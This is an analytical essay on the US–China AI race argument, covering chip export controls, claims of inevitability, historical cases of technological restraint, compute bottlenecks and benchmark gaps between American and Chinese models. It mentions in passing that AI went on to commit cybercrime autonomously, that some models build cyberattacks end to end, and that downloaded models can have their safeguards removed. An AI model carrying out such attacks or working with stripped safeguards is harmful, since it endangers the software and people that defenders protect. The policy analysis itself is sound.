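The disagreement comes partly from different ideas of what winning means. Biden's officials feared that China would reach AGI first, so they tried to deny it computing power. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is close. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. For Sacks, winning means that the world runs on American technology, which is a reason to export chips.

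People use the goal of staying ahead of China to argue both for selling it chips and for banning the sales. That doesn't necessarily make the argument false, but the goal alone doesn't settle which policy is better. The choice depends on whether extra chips would help Chinese developers more than dependence on Nvidia would hold them back. Each side can cite evidence from the years since 2022. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the export controls raised the cost and uncertainty of AI development in China, and also describes Chinese developers adapting with models that need less computing power.

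Trump's policy has moved between the two positions. In December 2025 he allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a powerful chip though not its best, to approved Chinese customers, provided the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Neither version of the race argument explains that fee, which would not reduce any danger the chips pose to American security and would only discourage any sales that help America win. By May 2026 Washington had cleared ten Chinese firms to buy the H200, according to a Reuters report cited in *The Closing Window* (2026).

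A scandal at Nvidia then strengthened the case for controls. In November Huang resigned over an affair with a woman whom press reports linked to Chinese intelligence. He returned 11 days later at Trump's urging. While he was gone, the company announced that it had stopped shipping the H200 to China. After 11 hours of questioning in Congress, he admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China (Gioino 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*).

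At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that "losing this race is not an option" and that the door to advanced chips must be "slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also wanted to keep American AI away from the Chinese military, but said in the same speech that the country needed to rein in unlimited AI development. Both statements appear in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

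On the same day, Scott agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The government already withholds those chips, so the act would mainly stop a president from bargaining them away. Beijing had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

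### The charge that critics serve Beijing

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on regulating AI. Leamer's article, published two days later, described them as "CCP-affiliated academics" and said that socialist senators and China's leaders both wanted to slow America down. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, alleged a coordinated Chinese campaign against American data centres and said that politicians such as Sanders were "walking right into it". If meeting Chinese experts to discuss AI serves Beijing, the same objection would apply to the administration. The week after the panel, the Wall Street Journal reported that the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

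Leamer's evidence consists of stories in foreign state media. Global Times complained about the energy that American data centres use, China Daily and the broadcaster CGTN blamed them for rising electricity bills, and Russian and Iranian outlets carried similar material. These stories show that Beijing likes to publicise American complaints, and perhaps that it hopes to encourage them, but not that the coverage changed any American's mind. People can also learn about higher electricity costs from their own bills.

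Wayne Christian, a Texas official who oversees the oil and gas industry, went further in the Washington Examiner's *Don't let China sabotage our future with AI data center fearmongering* (2026). He relied on a report in which the advocacy group Power the Future suggested that Chinese state-linked outlets "may have" helped to fund opposition to data centres as well as amplify it. He qualified the claim with "if proven". Christian also said he shared many of his constituents' concerns about water, electricity and land, and that both conservatives and liberals were joining the opposition. These points suggest that the opposition would exist without foreign money. He combined the inevitability claim with the race argument, writing that AI "is here" and that the only question is who will control it.

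The investor Kevin O'Leary has said outright that China funds the movement against data centres. Food & Water Watch's *The Real "AI Race" Isn't With China* (2026) replies that he has no evidence and that Fox News had to retract its coverage of his claims. Food & Water Watch campaigns against data centres, so it is defending itself, and it overreaches when it says that evidence for O'Leary's claim cannot exist. Foreign governments try to exploit real grievances in other countries, and investigators could look for payments. If they found any, the groups that took the money would deserve serious blame, but data centres would still have the same effect on local water supplies.

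Food & Water Watch replies more broadly that the race story protects the industry from criticism. If companies can dismiss every environmental review or question about water as "helping China", it argues, they can avoid political debate altogether. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, likewise calls the arms-race story a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage. The institute adds that such stories make AI's present course appear inevitable.

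The companies' interest in the argument helps to explain why officials in Washington hear it so often, but does not make it false. Transformer accepts that some who warn about China are sincere. Public Citizen, a consumer group, has counted one in four federal lobbyists as working on AI. With that many people paid to persuade officials, how often the argument is repeated is little guide to the strength of the evidence for it. The critics have interests too. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that the site describes as having close links with Anthropic. Anthropic favours strict chip controls and competes with several of the companies in Transformer's investigation.

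### Policy in December 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the local ballot measures on the subject, which CNBC counted as 41 in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

The White House has partly moved away from its position of early 2026. Bullock dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Until then, he writes, the administration had dismissed national security worries about AI and had mainly tried to override state safety laws. On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump, who then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to deal with AI (CBS News, *Trump announces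 formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*).

On 3 December that task force met six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January. The accord remains nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, so a company that missed a deadline would not be breaking the law, though it would face embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

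Congress has stronger bills before it but has passed none of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

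The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer, conflicts most directly with the race argument. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities, and Hashim and colleagues think it could effectively ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt development, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into force.

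## Whether AI is inevitable

The race argument assumes that people will build advanced AI whatever anyone decides. Nobody can undo the AI that already exists, because people around the world have downloaded open-weight models and can keep running them. But the assumption is about far more advanced systems. People who call those systems inevitable may mean that somebody will build them eventually, that they will arrive soon whatever governments do, or that every school, office and public agency will have to accept them.

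*On Inevitability* (2026), a blog post about superintelligence, criticizes people for treating "eventually" as if it meant "now". Almost anything will happen over the whole future of humanity, so calling a technology inevitable on that scale gives no reason to build it today. The post suggests attaching a number of years to the claim, which is useful because a law that delays a technology by twenty years can matter a great deal even if it cannot last for ever.

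The same post notes that in five years AI went from barely being able to write a coherent sentence to committing cybercrime on its own. Progress that fast makes a permanent technical barrier unlikely and early predictions of AI's arrival more believable. It is weaker evidence that AI will arrive soon whatever governments do, because the leading developers had enormous funding and few legal limits, and hardly anyone tried to slow them.

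It shows even less about whether a school has to use AI. In Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston describes the usual argument that people must learn to use the technology or be left out of the future, and that anyone who resists is as hopeless as the hand weavers who fought mechanical looms. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) objects that institutions in health care, policing and finance already deploy AI with little democratic oversight, as if they had no political choice to make. Other technologies suggest that they do have a choice. Aaron Thierry (2026), who studies the climate movement, points out that genetically modified crops dominate American farms but remain marginal in Europe, where regulation and public opposition held them back.

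Even if a prediction is sound, no one has to welcome the outcome. Belmont (2026), in *Is “AI” Inevitable?*, grants that nuclear weapons were probably always likely, but argues that this did not make them good or mean that people should have accepted them passively.

### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than people's choices shape technology. Scholars now use the term mainly as a criticism. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, writers such as Langdon Winner and Jacques Ellul described technology almost as a force with a will of its own. Later historians, known as social constructivists, studied particular inventions closely and found that their development involved people with competing aims and many dead ends. The bicycle, for example, could have ended up looking different.

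Allan Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on this dispute and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the two groups were looking at different scales. Historians who study one invention closely see the decisions people made, while those who study centuries see patterns that no one seems to have chosen, such as the steady rise in the speed of transport.

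Dafoe explains these patterns by military and economic competition. A society can ignore a new technology, but if a rival gains an advantage from it, the society must eventually adopt it or lose resources to the rival. His main example is Japan, where the Tokugawa shoguns' government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Japan did without firearms for roughly 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and cannon, and within a generation Japan was copying Western industry as fast as it could. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, similarly argue that countries in general adopt technology faster when they compete harder, because their leaders fear attack or coercion and do more to speed up adoption.

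This is the best theoretical support for the inevitability claim, but it covers less than its users often assume. Competition puts much more pressure on a country's army and exporting industries than on its primary schools, so a country could use AI in logistics and weapons design while keeping it out of classrooms. Japan's isolation also lasted two centuries, partly because the sea protected it. A country that renounced AI could not expect to hold out nearly that long, but how long it could would depend on what its rivals did.

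### How the claim can help to make itself true

The Brownstone writer Bate advises scrutinising claims of inevitability, and one good reason to do so is that people act on them. Investors who think that somebody will build advanced AI anyway put money into the company most likely to get there first, engineers go to work where the funding is, and officials stop considering limits that they expect to fail. AI then arrives sooner than it would have if everyone had thought the outcome was undecided. Fisher (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, finds that the belief that AI will transform society creates pressure to gain a first-mover advantage.

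At Senate hearings in 2023, for example, Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, said that "The AI genie is already out of the bottle", as *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* records. Senator Richard Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee holding the hearings, so he was one of the few people in a position to bring about a pause in AI development. He thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away and knew that some experts wanted a pause, but he said, "I don't think it's going to happen."

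Executives encourage this way of thinking. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that 2024 essays by Altman and Amodei both present the commercial decisions of particular firms as the natural direction of human history. Altman, for instance, describes thousands of years of discovery leading through melted sand to computer chips and AI. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, calls such forecasts "politics masked as predictions". The newsletter The Convivial Society calls it curious that some people who are supposedly convinced of AI's inevitability still use their wealth and power to impose it.

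Belief and money cannot always create demand for a technology, however. Meta spent about $100 billion on the metaverse, a virtual world that Zuckerberg promoted as the next big thing, and according to Belmont abandoned it because nobody cared. AI has attracted users because it does useful things, which talk could not have made it do. Belief in AI's power also doesn't always discourage opposition. Yudkowsky and Soares campaign against superintelligence because they expect companies to succeed in building it. The self-fulfilling effect is probably real, but none of these works measures how much sooner it brings AI about.

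### The case that nobody can stop it

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the fullest case for inevitability in *The future of AI is already written*. They write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream that runs down into a valley and reaches the bottom whatever barriers people put up.

Barnett and his co-authors first cite simultaneous discoveries. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886 without knowing of each other's work. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. If inventions appear soon after their prerequisites do, stopping one inventor achieves little. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the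 model two years later. Dafoe similarly points out that the basic methods for training neural networks existed long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful, and that once it was, any doctoral student could experiment with them.

AI is also harder to restrain than aluminium. Developers publish many of their methods, and anyone can copy software. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Whoever breaks an agreement to hold back gains capabilities that everyone else has given up, and the reward is greater for more capable systems. Barnett and colleagues conclude that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages. They cite Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, which smugglers defeated, and American controls on strong encryption, which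 collapsed in the 1990s as the software spread online.

They concede, though, that governments may be able to delay or regulate such a technology. Their argument therefore supports the claim that somebody will eventually build advanced AI, but not that it will arrive soon whatever anyone does. This difference is central for people who want time to make AI safe.

The comparison with earlier inventions is also weaker than it looks. Bell and Gray could work with modest equipment, but *On Inevitability* observes that even a slight advance in frontier AI takes hundreds of billions of dollars, and that only the United States and China are in the running. It asks how something inevitable can be so centralised. Its claim that there are in effect only two frontier companies is an exaggeration, since Google also builds frontier models. But unlike encryption software, which needed no special factory,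 frontier AI may still depend on a few suppliers that a government can restrict, even if several firms make the same discovery at the same time.

Other critics think that people can at least choose the order in which technologies arrive. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, argues that developers can speed up safer technologies relative to more dangerous ones. Dafoe considers this idea important and gives the example that someone could have invented the seatbelt before the car. He says it is difficult because someone has to spot two workable paths before the market does and then predict where each will lead. The researcher Jan Kulveit objects that the Mechanize essay ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. That may happen, but the case against inevitability is stronger when it rests on what people have already achieved than on the hope that they will cooperate better.

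### Technologies that people held back

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists dozens of technologies that governments, scientists or investors delayed or abandoned, among them nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. He warns that people forget weapons nobody built, or assume afterwards that they could never have worked. On his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly draws nearly the opposite lesson. He finds cases like Japan's abandonment of firearms fascinating mainly because they are so rare. But Kelly is counting technologies that a society used and then gave up, while many of those on Maas's list never came into use. Declining to build a technology seems easier than giving it up, which favours restraint on future AI systems over trying to withdraw present ones.

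Asilomar is the example AI researchers know best. In 1974, biologists who had just learned to splice DNA from different organisms halted some of their experiments. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California, agreed on safety rules and went back to work. Genetic engineering then grew into a large industry. The episode shows that scientists can agree to slow down, but these biologists never meant to stop for good.

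Human reproductive cloning has stayed off limits for much longer. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, dozens of countries then banned cloning people, and thirty years later Thierry finds no credible case of a cloned human. Barnett and his co-authors reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any advantage, so one generation's restraint proves little. They are probably right, since hardly anyone had a strong reason to break the ban.

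Blinding lasers are a better test, because they were working weapons and the countries that renounced them were rivals. China was marketing one when it and the other major powers agreed to a ban in 1995. The protocol forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies can still use range-finders and other lasers, even if these sometimes damage eyesight by accident. A similar rule for AI might forbid particular uses, but it would do little to stop developers from building more capable systems.

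The history of nuclear weapons partly supports both sides, because governments limited the bomb's spread but acted too late to prevent its invention. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. By Maas's count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Treaties, inspections, export controls and American promises to defend allies all helped. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, failed, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers tend to take it as a warning.

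The supersonic airliner is the closest of these cases to the race argument, and it shows that a correct prediction that rivals will build a technology does not make it worth having first. Congress cut off money for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the government banned supersonic civilian flight over land because of the noise. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, but only 14 entered commercial service, the fuel costs were enormous, and the last retired in 2003. The United States lost the race but continued to sell airliners to most of the world.

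Restraint has also failed because a government secretly broke its commitment. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran a huge hidden programme that Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* cites Soviet biological weapons research as the best example of a government doing in secret what others regard as unethical. A ban on AI that lacked inspections could be broken in the same way.

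### What made restraint hold

AI Impacts gives examples that complicate the obvious objection that most of these technologies had fewer uses than AI or were worth less money. It estimates that geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere) could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for about a thousandth of that amount, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most research. In the United States, safety regulation made nuclear power plants ten times as expensive to build.

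These technologies were valuable to the world, but it was less clear who could profit from them. No one could charge everyone who benefits from a cooler climate, for example, whereas AI companies can charge for what they build. AI Impacts regards uncertainty about who would have profited as the main reason to doubt that its cases show resistance to strong temptation. Nuclear power also had substitutes, such as coal and gas, but there may be no substitute for an AI system that does most intellectual work better than people.

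Maas adds that restraint was easier when a technology needed years of work with nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled the field, or when the public disliked the technology. In 2022 he judged these conditions absent or weaker for AI. The first condition does not hold now, because developers sell each model while they train the next. Public dislike has become more of an obstacle, at least to data centres, as the local votes of November 2026 showed.

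Inspectors would have a harder job with AI than with nuclear power. A half-built reactor is easy to recognise, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. Missing a violation could also have worse consequences. Nuclear waste grows roughly in proportion to the number of plants, whereas a single AI system might endanger everyone, so a ban as effective as nuclear regulation might still not be enough.

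### The chip supply as a point of restraint

Frontier AI resembles nuclear weapons in one important way, since making it requires scarce equipment that is hard to produce. A few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, describes how governments could use this bottleneck. They would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory so that none went anywhere else. The United States already uses part of the bottleneck through its export controls, but it is unclear whether Washington and Beijing would agree to use the rest together.

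The method works much better on training than on use. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on a few. Governments would have to act before a dangerous model existed, because afterwards they would have to find small machines and copies of the model file. According to the paper, a country could not prove to others that it had deleted every copy.

The bottleneck is also getting wider. Smugglers and ordinary buyers are spreading chips to more places, and researchers are learning to train models across several small data centres instead of one large one. Better methods also reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year according to estimates in the paper. Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today. If the requirement fell to a third each year, a training run of the same length would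 still need about 3,700 chips after three years, and it would take more than ten years to get down to one. If it fell sixtyfold each year, a single chip would be enough in under three years. Neither trend need continue that far, and better chips would shorten both periods, but with a range this wide, nobody can predict with much confidence how long the bottleneck will last.

Governments could block superintelligence for longer only by restricting research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes banning work on more efficient AI chips and on ways of making chips that inspectors could not track, as well as research that advances AI's abilities. This goes far beyond regulating a few companies and comes close to the central control of research that Bate fears. It would also be hard to enforce, because research is harder for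 inspectors to monitor than chips.

*The Closing Window* recommends starting with cheaper steps, such as recording where chips are and building location trackers into new ones, which would keep a halt possible without committing anyone to it. It describes continued algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model's weights as almost impossible to reverse, and argues that people probably could not recognise the point of no return in advance. If that is right, governments can still affect when advanced AI arrives, but they could lose that ability by waiting.

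## Whether the United States and China are running the same race

The race argument also assumes that the United States and China are racing for the same thing. Their companies compete directly for some customers, but the two governments have set different goals. Which country is ahead depends heavily on what one measures.

### What each country is pursuing

America's leading AI companies openly aim at AGI or systems beyond it, and spend accordingly. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, Graylin puts American technology firms' commitments to AI infrastructure at more than $800 billion a year for 2025 to 2027. Graylin has spent 35 years helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China. The White House is less focused on AGI than the companies are, because some of Trump's advisers care more about exporting American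 technology.

Chinese policy documents mainly concern the use of AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. Its headline adoption targets are for AI devices, agents and similar applications to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. The plan sets no date for AGI. In October 2025 the Communist Party issued its recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan. The Party called for putting AI Plus fully into effect, named robots and other AI with a physical body as a future industry, and asked for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other technologies that China still buys from abroad. President Xi Jinping had also stressed practical application and self-reliance when he spoke to the Politburo about AI in April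 2025.

Experts on China generally accept that the approaches differ. Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman discussed the two strategies and the reasons for them in a June 2026 Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* It is less clear how much of China's approach is a preference and how much is a response to a shortage of chips. According to a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis summarised in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), American laboratories use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximise performance, while Chinese firms accept somewhat weaker models in return for efficiency. The countries are in different races if Beijing really prefers factory robots to AGI, but if Chinese developers are simply short of chips, they may join the American race as soon as they have enough.

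Beijing's conduct suggests that shortage isn't the whole explanation. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China, the Chinese government made companies get its approval before buying. Graylin reported in spring 2026, based on remarks by the US Commerce Secretary, that Nvidia had apparently sold none. Turning down chips makes more sense if Beijing wants independence from American suppliers and is willing to wait for it than if it wants AGI as soon as possible.

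### Four kinds of race

Graylin distinguishes four kinds of competition in AI. In a simple race, the first to reach a set mark wins, as when a laboratory tops a benchmark. In an arms race, each side keeps secrets and tries to deny technology to the other. An innovation race, such as those in robotics and AI agents, has many rounds and many winners. In a platform race, competitors try to get other people to build on their technology, and there is no finish line. He argues that Washington invests in simple races and arms races, while China increasingly competes on innovation and platforms, where he thinks the lasting value is.

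The distinction is useful, but it doesn't cleanly separate the two countries. An American official who wants the world to run on Nvidia chips is thinking about platforms, and some Chinese laboratories want AGI. Platform races are also more harmful than Graylin suggests. Once a country's banks and ministries have built their systems around one supplier, a rival has to persuade them to switch one at a time. Models may be easier to replace than most platforms (Graylin notes that the most popular model on the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025), but chips and the software written for them take much longer to replace.

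Graylin also compares the two countries to players in a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. He casts the United States as pursuing the stag, artificial superintelligence, while China collects hares such as better factories and health care. The comparison fails if an American company can build superintelligence by itself, because the stag would then not require two hunters. Graylin answers that rivals would soon copy it, so his criticism of American strategy depends on his view that leads in AI are brief.

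### How far behind Chinese frontier models are

A gap in months measures how long ago the best American models were as good as a Chinese model is now. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculates it from an index that combines many benchmark results. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, scored 144.6. OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 in April 2025, which puts the DeepSeek model more than seven months behind. But the margin of error on DeepSeek's score runs from about 141 to 147, and American models crossed that range between roughly January and July 2025. The lag could therefore be anywhere from about five to ten months.

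The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of AI models. It estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points better should succeed about 91 per cent of the time. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released in June.

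Other estimates concern only cyber capability, meaning skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. They include one from Britain's AI Security Institute, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and one from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI. Most estimates fall between four and eight months:

| Source | Models | Ability | Lag behind the frontier |
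|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, September 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
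| Epoch AI | Open-weight models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |

The last row compares open models with closed ones rather than China with America. It is still a rough guide to the gap between the two countries, because the best open-weight models of 2026 have been Chinese. All these estimates depend on the models that companies have let outsiders test, so they miss any stronger models that laboratories in either country keep private.

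Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, shows how much the choice of test matters. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the model had overturned the common view that China was six to eight months behind. Kimi K3 had come first in a ranking of front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. The ranking is based on people's votes for the result they prefer. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* gives its score as 1,679, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Kimi K3 to Fable 5 about 57 times in 100. But Kimi K3 solved only about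 39 per cent of FrontierMath's hardest problems, which experts wrote, and was far behind the best American models.

American and British government testers were less impressed than Axios. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models had to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the model was about six months behind overall, but added that "the months are denser now", meaning that AI was improving faster, so the same lag would leave a follower further behind in ability.

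The gap looks much smaller when measured as a percentage than in months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the two countries' top models 2.7 per cent apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3 per cent in October.

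A small percentage gap between two models' scores may only mean that the test is easy. On one set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 92.9, which put the Chinese model less than 2 per cent behind. On a harder test, rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 41.7 against 80.1, or 48 per cent behind. CAISI wrote the programming test and keeps it private, which makes it hard for developers to train their models on the answers. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but on a software test that CAISI wrote, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

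By autumn, observers disagreed about whether the gap between American and Chinese models was closing or widening. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the company's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's newest model was also strong at building cyberattacks from start to finish. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. A week later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

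The committees' conclusion is more convincing about safety than about the size of the gap. Barry still estimates a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. But anyone can download that model and remove its safeguards, so defenders have only those months to fix the flaws that such models can exploit.

### Compute, chips and electricity

The United States has a much larger lead in compute than in the quality of its models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. That comparison exaggerates the gap between the countries because it leaves out Alibaba and ByteDance, which are far richer. Even Graylin, who is sympathetic to China's approach, describes China's construction of AI infrastructure as a fraction of America's.

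He puts Chinese chips one or two generations behind the most advanced Western ones. Export controls have held back Chinese chipmakers, though he thinks they have also sped up China's search for substitutes. Developers have already trained some Chinese models on domestic chips, and the government has recently pushed leading laboratories to adapt their models to them before release.

China has the advantage in electricity. Graylin writes that it builds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. That figure overstates the extra electricity, because capacity is the most that power stations could produce at one moment, and solar panels and wind turbines usually produce much less. Most of the extra electricity also goes to factories, homes and vehicles rather than to AI.

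China's advantage in power only partly makes up for its disadvantage in chips. If a Chinese chip does half the work of an American one on the same electricity, a Chinese company needs twice as many chips and twice as much power to match an American data centre. China can find the extra power much more easily than the extra chips. American companies can get chips more easily and worry more about permits and grid connections. Lobbyists in each country can therefore truthfully say that it is short of something the other can get more easily.

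### Money, robots and users

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to the Stanford index. Such counts favour the United States because they miss much of the state support that Chinese developers receive. The House committees list state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing, which let leading Chinese developers keep prices low while making heavy losses.

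China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54 per cent of the world's new installations, while the United States installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Much of the difference reflects the size of Chinese manufacturing. Many of these robots also repeat fixed movements and use little AI, so the count is a better measure of how readily factories automate than of how advanced their AI is.

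China also does well on counts of research. Graylin cites an Australian Strategic Policy Institute tracker in which China leads in 66 of 74 critical technologies. But the tracker mainly counts highly cited papers, and a country can publish the best papers on chip design without being able to manufacture the best chips. The Stanford index shows a similar gap between research and products within AI, where China produced 41 per cent of the top papers but the United States produced 50 notable models to China's 30.

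Chinese open-weight models have spread quickly because they are cheap. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers software developers hundreds of models, four of the six most used in April 2026 were Chinese. Their prices there were as little as a seventeenth of what comparable American models cost, according to a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, translated into Chinese in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). OpenRouter's users are developers who shop around, so its rankings exclude people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy from OpenAI or Anthropic under contract. The rankings also exclude everyone who runs a downloaded model privately, so they undercount Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen models have had more than 700 million downloads, but one user can download a model many times and never use it for anything important.

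### The case that China is racing for AGI too

Several Chinese laboratories say they want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that AGI was the company's destination, which was why it designed new kinds of model instead of building applications on existing ones. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025 and named artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Earlier that year, Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is a small fraction of American spending, but far more than Alibaba would need if it only wanted to build cheap chatbots.

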